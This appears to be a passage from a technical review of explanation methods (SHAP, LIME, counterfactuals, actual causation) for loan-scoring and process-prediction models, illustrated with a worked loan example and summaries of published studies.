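All of these rows are correct. Each explains why this applicant scored higher than a particular other person, and the explanations differ because that person changes from row to row.

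In practice, developers usually take a whole group from the training data as the reference and average the results, so the ranking of reasons depends on who is in the group. Suppose that some members have none of the three facts and the rest have just one, a short time in the job. If more than a quarter of the group are in new jobs, the second request for documents ranks above time in the job. A lender that starts to attract younger customers could therefore see its stated reasons change when it updates the reference group, even if it does not change the model.

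### Which list a lender could send

American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, and each reason must be a factor they actually scored. A notice based on the comparison with people in new jobs would correctly list the debt ratio and the number of requests for documents. But it would omit the length of employment, even though the applicant would have got the loan after a year in the job. It would be hard to argue that length of employment wasn't a principal reason, so the notice would probably break the rule.

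The applicant who scores 0.40 has the highest score the lender approves. Using this applicant as the reference is the closest equivalent to one of the two methods in the official commentary, which compares refused applicants with those who only just passed. This comparison attributes the whole difference to time in the job and leaves out the debt ratio, although a lower debt ratio would also have got the refused applicant the loan. A lender could defend the resulting list because the commentary accepts similar methods, but the refused applicant could attack it because it omits a factor that would have changed the result.

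Only one of the four comparisons, with an applicant who has none of the facts, produces a list of all three, which is the safest notice to send. A lender with 30 inputs and room for about four reasons cannot list every input. It should choose its reference group before seeing any results and record the choice. Otherwise it could drop an embarrassing reason, such as its own second request, by picking a group in which everyone was asked twice.

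Attributions expressed as percentages still depend on the reference group. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer tells a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. A lender could similarly tell the applicant in case 1 that the debt ratio had a 47% impact, time in the job 31% and document requests 22%. If the reference group were people in new jobs, the lender could instead say 70% for the debt ratio and 30% for document requests. Customers can't interpret either set of figures without knowing the reference group.

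### LIME's procedure

LIME approximates the model near one case with a simpler model that people can read. It works in five steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its inputs at random.
2. Submit the copies to the model and record the scores.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the scores, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, so that it is most accurate for the copies with the largest weights.
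5. Report how much each input counts in the simple model.

The loan model has only eight possible applicants, so there is no need to sample. If each copy's weight halves with every fact that differs from case 1, the best-fitting simple model gives 0.311 to the debt ratio, 0.211 to time in the job and 0.144 to the second request. SHAP ranks the three facts in the same order when the reference applicant has none of them, but its values differ.

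These numbers describe the simple model, so their accuracy depends on how well it fits the original model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, makes this point and recommends checking how accurately the simple model mimics the original near the case. The table also includes a version in which each change to a copy cuts its weight to a tenth, so the closest copies count for much more.

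| Applicant | Loan model | Simple model, weight halves | Simple model, weight falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three facts (case 1) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| High debt ratio and second request | 0.40 | 0.452 | 0.42 |
| None of the facts | 0.10 | −0.004 | −0.13 |

With the gentler weighting, the simple model puts an applicant with a high debt ratio and a second request just above the cut-off of 0.45. This wrongly implies that a longer time in the job would not have helped the applicant in case 1. The steeper weighting gets this right, but it gives an applicant with none of the facts a negative risk of default. That is not a serious fault in itself, because LIME is only meant to work near one case and this applicant is far from it. But the user has to decide how near is near enough, and here that setting changes the advice.

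### From three facts to a running case

The loan model receives one row with three columns, so each column gets one share. Many models for running cases read the events one after another, so every field of every event is an input. Galanti, Coma-Puig and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring*, applied Shapley's formula to a recurrent neural network of this kind. They turned each text field into yes-or-no columns, one for each value it can take.

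In the sample log, the activity can take six values and the "Done by" field can take five. With the debt ratio and the months in the job, each event has 13 columns, so the first five events of case 1 would produce 65 shares. One of them would belong to "Documents requested" at the fourth event. An exact calculation would need a score for each of the 2⁶⁵ combinations, so the software estimates the shares from a much smaller sample.

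Galanti and colleagues shorten the list by discarding shares close to the average. This can hide a strong reason. If the lender stores the debt ratio with every event, as in the sample log, the model may draw a little on each of the five copies. All five small shares could then be discarded, although together they would be the largest item on the list.

The reference is also harder to choose for a trace than for an applicant. Sahatova, Oyamada and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring*, build one from a typical event, using the average of each numerical field and the most common value of each text field. They repeat this event until it fills the prefix. For case 1, the reference might be an application with five "Documents received" events and nothing else. No real application looks like that, but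 the method measures every share against the model's score for it.

Sahatova and colleagues also object that readers learn little from a long list of shares for single events, because the meaning of an activity depends on what happened around it. They first cut the trace into segments, then use SHAP to divide the prediction among them. Each step from one activity to the next is scored −log p, where p is how often the second activity directly follows the first in the log. The algorithm cuts the trace wherever a cut lowers the total score by more than a fixed penalty.

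In the sample log, a request for documents always follows the submission, and documents always arrive after a request, so both steps have a negative log probability of 0. A new request follows the arrival of documents only one time in three, which gives a value of 1.10. If the penalty for a cut were below 1.10, the algorithm would cut case 1 between its third and fourth events, leaving one segment for each round of documents.

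A process manager can act on the finding that the second round of documents raised the estimated risk, but it is less useful for the notice to the applicant. Each segment's share of the prediction covers everything recorded in its events, including the debt ratio, so it mixes the applicant's finances with the lender's paperwork.

LIME works on the same encoded rows. It makes altered copies of a row, for example by changing the activity at the fourth event or setting the number of requests to one, and measures how the score changes. Deciding which copies are close to the original is difficult because there is no obvious distance between two traces. Mehdiyev and colleagues describe two attempts that treated cases as close if the neural network's last hidden layer computed similar numbers for them.

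### The data behind the research

Mehdiyev and colleagues reviewed 107 studies of explainable process prediction, most of them published since 2020. Finance is the most common field, with 55 studies, followed by healthcare with 31, customer support with 25 and manufacturing with 16. Some studies count in more than one field.

The figure for finance overstates how much researchers know about lending. The review's finance category includes purchase orders at a paint company, farm subsidies in Germany and travel expenses at a Dutch university. The studies share a small set of logs, because few organisations publish theirs. Of the 107 studies, 61 used at least one log from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge (BPIC), a series of real event logs released for researchers to analyse. The most used log, from the 2012 challenge, records loan applications at a Dutch financial institution and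 appears in 26 studies. Only 46 studies tested their approach on two or more datasets.

The best-known loan logs record whether the customer accepted an offer, cancelled or was refused, but not whether customers later repaid. A model trained on them learns to forecast what the bank and its customers will do, and an explanation of its output shows which facts usually came before a refusal. That could help a manager, but it describes the bank's past habits, not the risk of default that the model in case 1 estimates.

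The gap is wider in healthcare. The two main public logs cover gynaecology patients at a Dutch hospital and patients with sepsis. None of the 14 logs the review lists as most used contains an insurer's decisions on treatment requests. Researchers have therefore tested these methods little, if at all, on the cases where patients most need a reason.

The most common task was predicting the outcome of a case (65 studies), compared with 30 studies for the next event and 23 for times. Readable models appeared in 64 studies and black boxes in 59, and some studies used both. The most common black boxes were deep neural networks (38 studies), gradient boosting (26) and random forests (16). These counts don't show how often the field uses black boxes, since the reviewers left out studies that didn't try to explain them.

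### An Italian bank's account closures

Galanti and colleagues give a clear early example of attribution in banking, using an Italian bank's log of 32,429 closed accounts and 212,721 events. Customers or the bank can request a closure, and the bank wanted to know which running cases would take too long, cost too much or need rework. A neural network forecast the remaining time with an average error of 4.37 days, in a process that takes 15.5 days.

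One of the two forms of explanation was a table for each running case, listing the main facts that raised or lowered the forecast. One case had a forecast of about five days and two hours. A director's involvement raised it, and the fact that the bank had started the closure lowered it. Producing each forecast and its explanation took about half a second.

The second form was a heat map for the whole model. Each entry was the number of prefixes in which a fact lengthened the forecast minus the number in which it shortened it. The largest entry in magnitude was −71,598, for accounts whose closure had nothing to do with an inheritance. The entries don't measure how many days the forecast changed by, so a fact that shortens many forecasts by an hour would get a larger negative entry than one that shortens a few by a month.

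In this case the fact also had a large effect, as closures after a death took 29 days on average and others took 14. Galanti and colleagues report that the explanations matched what the bank's own analysts had found, and that the software took a few days while the analysts had needed long studies. A match with known facts is reassuring, though it is weaker evidence than a surprising result that later proves correct. The team left it to later work to study whether staff could understand the heat maps.

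### Finding and repairing a model's errors

Developers can also use attributions to look for mistakes. Rizzi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues (2023) automate this in *Explain, Adapt and Retrain*. They train a model, test it on cases it has not seen and use SHAP to find the inputs that mattered most in each forecast. They then look for combinations of values that are common in the wrong forecasts but rare in the right ones. In the training data, they replace those values with random ones and retrain the model so that it can no longer rely on the misleading pattern.

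The researchers tested the procedure by planting faults for it to find. In an invented log of 4,800 insurance claims, the correct label depended on the customer being under 60 and having gold status. They altered the training labels so that customers with silver status counted too, and the procedure correctly identified silver status as the source of the errors. After retraining, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.76 to 0.96. In tests with two other planted faults, the score rose less, from 0.58 to 0.75 and from 0.59 to 0.70.

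The team tested 21 models on logs from real organisations, covering seven prediction tasks with three encodings each. When they randomised only the three strongest patterns, 19 models improved and two stayed the same. With five or ten patterns, two models got worse in each case. One model for building permits rose from 0.43 to 0.97 with three patterns, stayed at 0.43 with five and reached 0.97 again with ten. Because the results were so erratic, the procedure probably did not reliably find the cause of the errors.

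Some of the repaired models were still poor. The best score for forecasting which sepsis patients would return to the emergency room within 28 days was 0.56, while a model that always forecast the more common outcome would score about 0.46. The team compared the retrained models only with the originals, not with models retrained after randomising other inputs, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from SHAP's choice of inputs.

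The lender in case 1 could make little use of this procedure, because it requires knowing which forecasts were wrong and the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The procedure would also leave the model's use of the second request for documents unchanged as long as that request helped to predict default.

### Disagreement and instability

*XAI in the context of Predictive Process Monitoring* (Elkhawaga, Abuelkheir and Reichert, 2022) found that LIME and SHAP seldom agreed on which inputs mattered most to a prediction, or on how strongly and in which direction those inputs moved it. The study compared the two methods on individual cases from 27 event logs, using a gradient boosting model and a logistic regression. Where their top inputs overlapped, the two methods ranked them differently. This matters to a lender, who would hope to get the same main reasons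 from both methods.

The 27 logs come from only three public ones, covering sepsis patients, Italian traffic fines and Dutch loan applications, which the researchers labelled and cut in different ways. The result is therefore less broad than it would be with 27 independent logs. LIME describes how the model behaves around one case, while SHAP explains the gap between a prediction and a reference, so some disagreement between them is expected and doesn't prove that either is wrong.

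It is more worrying when one method gives different results for the same case. When Elkhawaga and colleagues ran LIME several times on the same case with the same settings, the list of important inputs generally changed from run to run. LIME draws new randomly altered copies of the case each time. When the data have hundreds of columns, nearly all the copies are far from the original case, and the simple model fitted to them changes with the sample. The text fields of the loan log's events alone have 682 different values. In one loan case, however, the list was quite stable, scoring 93.7% on an index of how often the same inputs recur.

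An applicant who asked such a lender for its reasons twice could receive two different lists. The lender could prevent this by fixing the random numbers, so that the software always draws the same copies. The applicant would then get the same list each time, but it would still be one of many the method could have produced.

SHAP was steadier, giving identical rankings for the logistic regression in two runs over whole logs. For the gradient boosting model, the most important input stayed the same, but the order of the others changed in most logs. An input ranked fourth in one run could therefore rank fifth in the next and be left off a notice with room for four reasons. Two runs are too few to show how often this happens.

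Yaacov and colleagues ran a broader test in 2026 on 22 datasets from nine real logs, with up to 130,000 traces per dataset and up to 1,800 events per trace. They compared LIME and SHAP with their own method, which uses a formal definition of cause to look for the events that caused a prediction. Their method generally gave shorter and more stable explanations than either, and it ran in practical time on every dataset.

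Yaacov and colleagues designed the winning method, so an independent test would be useful. Their measures are also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method can give the same short, wrong answer every time. Researchers often test faithfulness by removing the inputs that a method ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes, but according to the 2025 survey, such tests have severe limitations. One problem is that removing an event from a trace can create a case that could never occur. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues write that there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. The loan case shows why it is hard to agree on one, since there are several correct ways to divide the 0.70 even though the whole model fits in a table of eight rows.

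### Linked events and impossible cases

SHAP and LIME change inputs separately, but the events in a process depend on each other. In case 1, the second request for documents led to the second delivery. Either method could create a copy of the case that removes the request but keeps the delivery. The model was not trained on any such case, but it will still return a score, and that score will count towards the explanation.

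Yaacov and colleagues avoid this by using only traces that the process could produce. They generate these with a simulator, which they can build from the event log if the organisation doesn't have one. The quality of the explanation then depends on the simulator, but a simulator's errors are easier to spot than hidden averaging over impossible cases.

When events are linked, it is also unclear which one should get credit for a prediction. One version of the loan model could use the number of times the lender requested documents, and another the number of times the applicant sent them. When applicants answer every request, the two numbers are equal and both versions give the same score. But if SHAP changes each input separately, it will credit requests in one version and deliveries in the other. The lender would make the same decisions with either version, but only the first version's explanation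 would show applicants that the lender's own action counted against them.

A different form of SHAP accounts for the link between the inputs and splits the credit between them, so it would give a share to an input that the model doesn't use. A US lender couldn't safely put that input in a notice, because the reasons have to be factors it actually scored. Changing each input separately suits the notice better, even though it creates impossible cases.

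### Manipulated explanations

A company that wants to mislead people can exploit these weaknesses. Suppose a vendor's software contains two models, one that relies heavily on second requests for documents and one that ignores them. It uses the harmful model for cases that could occur and the harmless one for impossible cases, such as a delivery without a request. SHAP and LIME would collect many of their scores from the harmless model, so the second request would look less important than it is, even though real applicants would still be refused because of it.

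Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research that found people can manipulate post-hoc methods. This is more likely in lending than in a bank's internal planning, where a manager who explains a forecast of remaining time wants it to be right. A lender that explains a refusal may want the applicant to accept it, and the applicant usually can't run the model to check.

A supervisor with access to the model could test it on real past cases instead of artificial ones, by comparing the scores of pairs of applicants who differ only in the number of document requests. The supervisor should also ask for the reference group, the number of samples and the other settings used to produce the lender's reasons, and check whether the main reasons stay the same when those settings change.

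## Counterfactual and causal explanations of a case

An applicant who learns that their debt ratio added 0.283 to their estimated risk still doesn't know whether a lower ratio would have got them the loan. A counterfactual explanation states a change to the case that would have led to a different outcome, such as "we would have approved your application if your debt ratio had been 40% or less". In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) describe counterfactuals as answers to "why not" questions. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Predictive Business Process Monitoring*, Huang, Metzger and Pohl (2022) similarly argue that people usually want to know why a model made one prediction instead of another.

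### Which changes reverse the refusal

The eight-row table of the loan model is enough to find the counterfactuals for case 1. The last column shows the SHAP shares of the same facts, relative to an applicant with none of them.

| Fact removed | Estimated risk | Result at the 0.45 cut-off | SHAP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High debt ratio (A) | 0.30 | Approve | 0.283 |
| Short time in job (B) | 0.40 | Approve | 0.183 |
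| Second request (C) | 0.50 | Refuse | 0.133 |

SHAP attributes part of the score to the second request, even though removing that request would not reverse the refusal. It explains how high the score is, while a counterfactual explains why the score falls on one side of the cut-off.

A counterfactual explanation must do more than reverse the outcome, since an applicant with no debts and 30 years in the same job would also get the loan. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) lists five common requirements for these explanations.

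| Demand | What it rules out in case 1 |
|---|---|
| Validity: the change must alter the prediction | "If we had asked for documents only once" |
| Closeness: the changed case must stay near the original | "If your debt ratio had been 5%", when 40% is enough |
| Sparsity: few facts may change | "If you had owed less and been in your job longer", when either is enough |
| Plausibility: the changed case must resemble real ones | "If you had been in your job for 30 years", to an applicant aged 35 |
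| Diversity: several counterfactuals must differ from one another | Offering only debt ratios of 40%, 39% and 38% |

Mehdiyev and colleagues point out that a counterfactual gives useful advice only if someone can change the facts it mentions. "If you had been ten years older" could meet all the other demands and still be no use to the applicant. In case 1, the applicant can make either of the two changes that would work. With an income of €3,000 a month, they could cut their monthly debt payments from €1,320 to €1,200, or they could wait five months, until they have been in the job for a year, and apply again.

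Four percentage points and five months have no common unit, so neither of these two changes is obviously smaller. The lender can mention both, but a model with hundreds of inputs may have thousands of valid counterfactuals. Somebody then has to decide which ones applicants see, and a lender could leave out those that mention its own paperwork.

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual, some of which describe a model's behaviour as a whole. They say most tools produce only one type and explain only single cases. In the loan model, for instance, every refused applicant would have been approved with a debt ratio of 40% or less. A supervisor would probably find that statement more useful than a counterfactual for one applicant.

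### Changing a case without breaking the process

Counterfactuals are harder to find when the model's input is a sequence of events, because changing one event alone can create an impossible case, as it can with SHAP and LIME. Without the second request in case 1, for example, the date of scoring would probably have moved from 11 March to 5 March. The search is also harder because there are so many possible sequences. The 36 kinds of activity in one of the public loan logs can form more than 10⁵⁴ different sequences of 35 events, and hardly any of them make sense as a loan application.

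Huang and colleagues designed a method called LORELEY to avoid impossible cases. It works in four steps:

1. Find past prefixes in the event log whose order of activities resembles that of the case.
2. Create artificial prefixes from them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters candidates and keeps the best ones.
3. Submit the artificial prefixes to the model and fit a small decision tree to its predictions.
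4. Look for the branches of the tree that lead to a different outcome, and choose the one with the fewest conditions that the case fails.

In the second step, the algorithm treats everything that describes the activities as one block. It can give an artificial case the activities of one real case and the loan amount of another, but it can't remove a request and keep the delivery. The result can still be odd, since a small loan might receive the history of a very large one.

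The team tested LORELEY on a neural network that predicted whether a Dutch lender would approve an application, refuse it or cancel it. LORELEY's trees matched the network's prediction for 97.69% of the artificial prefixes. In one case, a customer applied for €25,000 to take over an existing loan, and the network predicted a refusal. According to LORELEY, the network would have predicted an approval if the customer's credit score had been above 323 or if the application had been of a type other than "new credit".

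Neither would help this customer much. Their credit score was 0 in the log, which may only mean that the lender had no score for them. The main alternative to new credit was a higher limit on existing credit, which a new customer presumably can't request. *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns* (Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) makes the related criticism that LORELEY tends to mention facts nobody can change, such as a patient's age.

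LORELEY can also miss the effect of the process itself. Because it starts from similar cases, it will seldom compare a customer who received one offer with customers who received several, although the number of offers strongly affects the outcome in this log. In case 1, it might compare the applicant only with others whom the lender had asked for documents twice, which would hide the effect of the second request. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They used one log and one kind of model, and did not check whether repeated runs give the same explanation.

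Buliga and colleagues instead have the organisation write down the rules of its process. In their example, a letting agency uses software to forecast whether a negotiation over a flat will succeed. The agency always runs an automatic check before any manual one, and it contacts each customer by a single channel, such as phone or text message. An ordinary search finds five changes that would change the forecast from failure to success, but three of them break these rules. One of the other two is for the customer to send the required documents instead of booking an appointment.

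The program turns the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a trace one event at a time and moves between a few states. The program may replace an event only with one that would put the automaton in the same state as the original event. Since the original trace obeyed the rules, every altered trace does too, as the paper proves. A faster version never touches any activity named in the rules.

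This guarantee can prevent the program from showing whether an event mattered. Suppose the lender in case 1 adds a rule that documents may arrive only in answer to an open request. The fourth event, the second request, moves the automaton from "no open request" to "open request". No other activity does that, so the program would keep the second request in every alternative it produced. It also never adds or removes events, so it couldn't suggest a shorter trace. The lender would get only possible cases, but none of them would show whether the second request mattered.

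In tests on two loan logs, the faster version usually found closer and more plausible alternatives than an ordinary genetic algorithm in about the same time. On simpler, invented insurance claims, the ordinary algorithm did better when the rules covered few activities. The team measured quality by how much a trace changed and how near it was to a past case, so the results don't show whether staff would find the alternatives useful. Both this method and the one in an earlier paper on the same idea, *Guiding the generation of counterfactual explanations through temporal background knowledge* (2024), assume that someone has supplied correct rules.

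### Explaining by patterns of events

A manager may learn more from a pattern that recurs in many cases than from one altered trace. Vazifehdoostirani and colleagues build on PABLO, a method that generates artificial cases around the one in question and searches for patterns of activities that separate good outcomes from bad ones. In these patterns, one activity may directly follow another, follow it later, or happen at the same time. In case 1, a pattern might be "documents requested after documents received". A readable model then uses the presence or absence of each pattern to imitate the black box.

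Their new version also uses times, employees and other data. In their invented example, a model forecasts that a hospital patient with sepsis will return to the emergency room. The time between two blood tests seems to separate good forecasts from bad ones, while the order of the tests doesn't. If the second test comes more than two hours after the first, the model forecasts a discharge, and if it comes within 45 minutes, a return. The example isn't quite consistent, since the patient with the bad forecast and one with a good forecast both have gaps of exactly two hours. On real logs, adding the extra data improved the readable model by 2% to 20%, depending on the log.

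Sahatova and colleagues, who divide a prediction among segments of a trace, found recurring groups of events in a Dutch loan log, some typical of accepted applications and others of cancelled ones. Dividing the prediction among single events was slightly more faithful to the model. In logs where cases vary a lot, the segments became so short and specific that cases were hard to compare. Cases in hospital logs often vary this much, so patterns may work less well there than in lending.

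### Actual causes and responsibility

Sometimes no single change would reverse a refusal. Suppose the lender in case 1 becomes stricter and refuses every application with an estimated risk above 0.25.

| Facts removed | Facts left | Estimated risk | Result at the 0.25 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.30 | Refuse |
| B | A and C | 0.40 | Refuse |
| C | A and B | 0.50 | Refuse |
| A and B | C | 0.20 | Approve |
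| A and C | B | 0.20 | Approve |
| B and C | A | 0.30 | Refuse |

If the lender asks of each fact whether the refusal would have happened without it, the answer is always yes. Taken literally, this test would mean that nothing caused the refusal.

Yaacov and colleagues use a formal definition of cause that handles such cases. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl introduced the general framework, and Halpern later revised the definition. It starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that determine how some of them depend on others. An analyst can intervene on the model by setting a variable to a new value and working out what follows. A set of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

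1. The facts in X and the outcome all really occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if the facts in X had been different, possibly while some other facts, W, stayed as they really were.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

At the 0.25 cut-off, the refusal has two actual causes, A with B and A with C. The analyst doesn't need to hold any other fact fixed, so W is empty. Removing all three facts would also lead to approval, but the three together are not a cause because a smaller set is enough.

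The degree of responsibility measures how much a fact mattered. It is 1/(|X| + |W|), where |X| is the number of facts in a cause that contains the fact and |W| is the number of other facts held fixed. If several causes contain the fact, the analyst uses the one with the smallest |X| + |W|. A fact that belongs to no cause has a responsibility of zero. At the 0.25 cut-off, each of the three facts belongs to a cause with two members, so each has a responsibility of one half. At the original cut-off of 0.45, A and B are each causes on their own, so each has a responsibility of 1, and C has a responsibility of zero.

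These responsibility values depend on the lender's cut-off, but the SHAP shares do not, so responsibility is better suited to explaining a refusal than to explaining a score. However, it is a coarse measure. At the 0.25 cut-off, A, B and C all get the same value, even though A belongs to both causes and B and C to only one each.

The full list of causes also makes selective explanations easier to spot. The stricter lender could truthfully tell the applicant, "We would have approved your application if you had owed less and been in your job for a year." This explanation omits the lender's second request for documents. Without that request, a lower debt ratio alone would have been enough for approval.

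### Pre-emption and over-determination

Yaacov and colleagues use medical examples to show where simple counterfactuals fail. In one, a patient dies of a severe allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. The transfusion had also raised the patient's potassium to a level that would have been fatal a little later. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts first and prevents another from having the same effect. The patient would have died even without the allergic reaction, so a simple counterfactual test would wrongly rule it out as a cause.

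Halpern's definition avoids this mistake by letting the analyst hold a true fact fixed, here that the potassium did not kill the patient. With that fact fixed, the patient would have lived without the reaction, so the reaction was an actual cause. Its responsibility is one half, because the analyst changes one fact and holds another fixed.

Pre-emption can happen in lending too. Suppose a fixed rule rejects an applicant because of a bankruptcy, and the scoring model would have refused them at the next step anyway. A simple counterfactual test would show that the bankruptcy made no difference to the outcome, but a US notice would still have to name it.

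In the second example, a road accident leaves someone with a severe head injury and a ruptured aorta, the body's main artery. Either injury alone would have been fatal, so the death is over-determined. A counterfactual that removes both injuries doesn't show whether one would have been enough or both were needed. Responsibility distinguishes these cases because each injury has a responsibility of one half if either alone would have been fatal, and 1 if both were needed.

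The refusal at the 0.25 cut-off is over-determined in the same way. The high debt ratio alone gives a risk of 0.30, and so does a short time in the job combined with a second request.

Two of their other examples are badly chosen counterfactuals. One removes a patient's cardiac arrest but keeps the organ failure that caused it. The other removes both a road accident and the broken arm it caused, so it can't show that the broken arm had nothing to do with the death.

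### How the causal method performed

A lender or hospital rarely has a full causal model of its process, so Yaacov and colleagues estimate causes from traces. Their program, AC4PM, adds 100 simulated traces to those in the log, gets a prediction for each, and picks out those whose prediction differs from that of the case in question. In each of these, it finds the shortest prefix for which every known trace beginning with that prefix has the new prediction, and lists the events in the prefix that differ from the case. It discards a list if a shorter one contained in it also changes the prediction. The events on the remaining lists are the estimated causes.

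The program leaves out the part of the definition that holds other facts fixed, because forcing later events to stay the same could create an impossible trace. Holding a fact fixed is what solves the transfusion example, so the program as tested can't draw that distinction. It also calculates responsibility as 1 divided by one more than the number of events on the list. Each of a pair of causes would therefore get one third instead of one half, although the ranking of events stays the same.

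In the comparison with LIME and SHAP mentioned earlier, the team used a neural network and a gradient boosting model. They explained ten cases from each of the 22 datasets and ran each method ten times per case. Stability measures how similar the ten explanations of a case were, with a maximum of 1. Length is the share of a trace's events that an explanation needs to determine the prediction. The figures are averages over all the datasets.

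| Measure | Model explained | AC4PM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Neural network | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Stability | Gradient boosting | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Length | Neural network | 16% | 50% |
| Length | Gradient boosting | 14% | 32% |

AC4PM was clearly more stable than LIME for the neural network, but the two were about level for gradient boosting, each ahead on 11 datasets. AC4PM's explanations were much shorter than LIME's for both models. For the neural network, an explanation of a 50-event trace would contain about 8 events with AC4PM and about 25 with LIME.

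SHAP ran out of memory on 12 of the 22 datasets, including all six that came from loan applications. On the other ten, it competed better with the causal method, AC4PM, than LIME did. For gradient boosting, SHAP was more stable than AC4PM on eight of the ten, and its explanations were about as short. AC4PM's main advantage over SHAP was therefore that it could handle large logs.

The method was slow on long traces. It took 55 to 88 seconds to explain a case from the 2017 loan logs, while LIME took under 8. It was slowest on a hospital dataset, where it took about 11 minutes per case, against 41 seconds for LIME. An auditor who examines a few refusals could accept these times, but a lender that sends thousands of notices a week would need a lot of computing time.

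The team explained only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so the test doesn't show how well the method explains mistakes, which is when a patient or applicant may most need an explanation. The data also contained only the names of activities in order, without income, debts, diagnoses or test results. In case 1, such data could show that the lender asked for documents twice, but not that the applicant had a high debt ratio or a new job, so the program could trace a refusal only to the lender's own steps. The team plans to add other data later. Until then, the method is better suited to explaining how a process runs than why a person was refused.

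### Changing the score and changing the risk

A counterfactual shows what would change the model's output, but the same change may not affect the real outcome. In case 1, the lender could lower the score by not asking for documents a second time, but the applicant's chance of repaying would stay the same. *Generating Feasible and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) states explicitly that its counterfactuals refer to a predictive model and not a causal one. This distinguishes it from research that recommends what to do in a running case.

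The other two facts are less clear. Paying off a debt probably makes the applicant more likely to repay the new loan, but an applicant who pays off a credit card with money borrowed from a relative lowers the ratio on paper and still owes just as much. Five more months in the same job would take the applicant past the one-year limit but may not make the income any safer. People who stay in jobs may be careful with money, in which case waiting would change the score without making repayment more likely.

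An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused them needs only the counterfactual about the model, because the model's output decided the case. But that counterfactual doesn't guarantee approval later. If the lender changes its model or cut-off during those five months, the applicant could follow the advice and be refused again. A lender that intends the explanation as advice should therefore say how long it will apply.

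Treating a fact about a model as advice is more dangerous in medicine. The pneumonia model described earlier underestimated the risk to patients with asthma, so a valid counterfactual for a patient without asthma would be that having it would have lowered their estimated risk. Likewise, delaying the second blood test for sepsis patients might improve the forecast without helping anyone, because doctors may wait longer to repeat the test when a patient is doing well.

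*Case Level Counterfactual Reasoning in Process Mining* (2021) warns against explanations that recommend changing features which don't cause the result. It proposes deriving counterfactuals from structural equation models, which describe how the features of a case affect one another. Such a model could show that lowering the number of requests has no effect on repayment. But the lender would need knowledge from outside the log to build it, because requests and defaults can occur together in the log whichever one causes the other, or if something else causes both.

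### Recommendations for running cases

Prescriptive process monitoring recommends actions while a case is still open, so the difference between predicting a bad outcome and preventing it matters. Dees, de Leoni and colleagues tested this in a field experiment at UWV, the Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits (*What if Process Predictions are not followed by Good Recommendations?*, 2019). Each month UWV overpaid about 4% of its 300,000 recipients, usually because they had entered the wrong income on a form.

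The researchers trained a model on 73,153 past customers to predict who would be overpaid. From three possible responses, UWV's staff chose to email high-risk customers advice about common mistakes on the form. The experiment ran from August to October 2017. The new system covered 35,812 customers and emailed 6,747 of them, while UWV treated another 51,038 as usual.

The predictions were fairly good. The tenth of customers with the highest estimated risk accounted for 19% of overpayments, about twice what a random tenth would. But the emails had little or no effect. The overpayment rate was 3.8% in the group with the new system and 4.0% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the difference was real and due to the emails, they prevented an overpayment for roughly one in a hundred recipients.

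Only 294 customers clicked on a link in the email, and 10.9% of them were overpaid the next month. Three-quarters of them had other income to report, which makes the form harder to fill in, and half had been overpaid before, so the figure doesn't show that the advice did harm. UWV's problem was that nobody knew what would help, and explaining to staff why the model rated a customer as risky would not have solved it.

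*Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2021), a review of the field, distinguishes explaining a prediction from explaining the policy that triggers an action. For UWV, explaining the prediction would cover why a customer had a high estimated risk, while explaining the policy would cover why the agency sent an email instead of phoning, and why it did so only when the risk was above 0.8. The review found that research on explaining policies had not yet begun.

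*Explainable Process Prescriptive Analytics* (Padella, de Leoni and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that explains why it recommends a particular next step in a case. The system lists the steps that have followed the same history in past cases, forecasts the result of each and recommends the one with the best forecast. It then calculates each input's SHAP value before and after the recommended step and shows which values changed. The team demonstrated the system on cases from an Italian bank and from Volvo in Belgium.

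In case 1, a system of this kind that aimed for a low estimated risk would advise Ben on 9 March not to ask for documents again. The explanation would be that a second request adds 0.133 to the risk through the number of requests, and 0.033 each through the debt ratio and the time in the job. The last two shares rise, although neither fact has changed, because the model combines them with the second request. The explanation is faithful to the model, but the advice is bad because Ben would lower the score by not collecting papers that the lender may need.

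Counterfactuals can also produce the recommendation itself. In *Leveraging Counterfactuals for Prescriptive Process Analytics*, Le, Padella and colleagues (2025) search for a change to the next activity, or to the employee who does it, that would shorten a case by a chosen percentage. In one example, a bank's system predicted that an account closure would take 30 days, and the method looked for changes that would cut this to 27 or fewer. It recommended keeping the planned next step but giving it to a different employee.

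That employee may have been quick only because managers gave them the easy cases. If so, a hard one would take them as long as anyone else. Le and colleagues considered a live experiment impractical and tested the method with simulations based on five logs. It generally beat a rival method that picked the employee at random. The largest gains came in a Colombian university's process for recognising academic credits, but they are also the least reliable, because the forecasts were worst there, with an average error of about 75% of the average duration.

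Newer work tries to estimate the effects of actions directly. *SCOPE* (De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where staff can step in several times, such as by calling a customer and later offering a discount. The method first estimates the effect of each possible action at the last decision, then moves back one decision at a time, taking into account what the best later choices would achieve. It learns these effects from past cases, without a simulation of the process.

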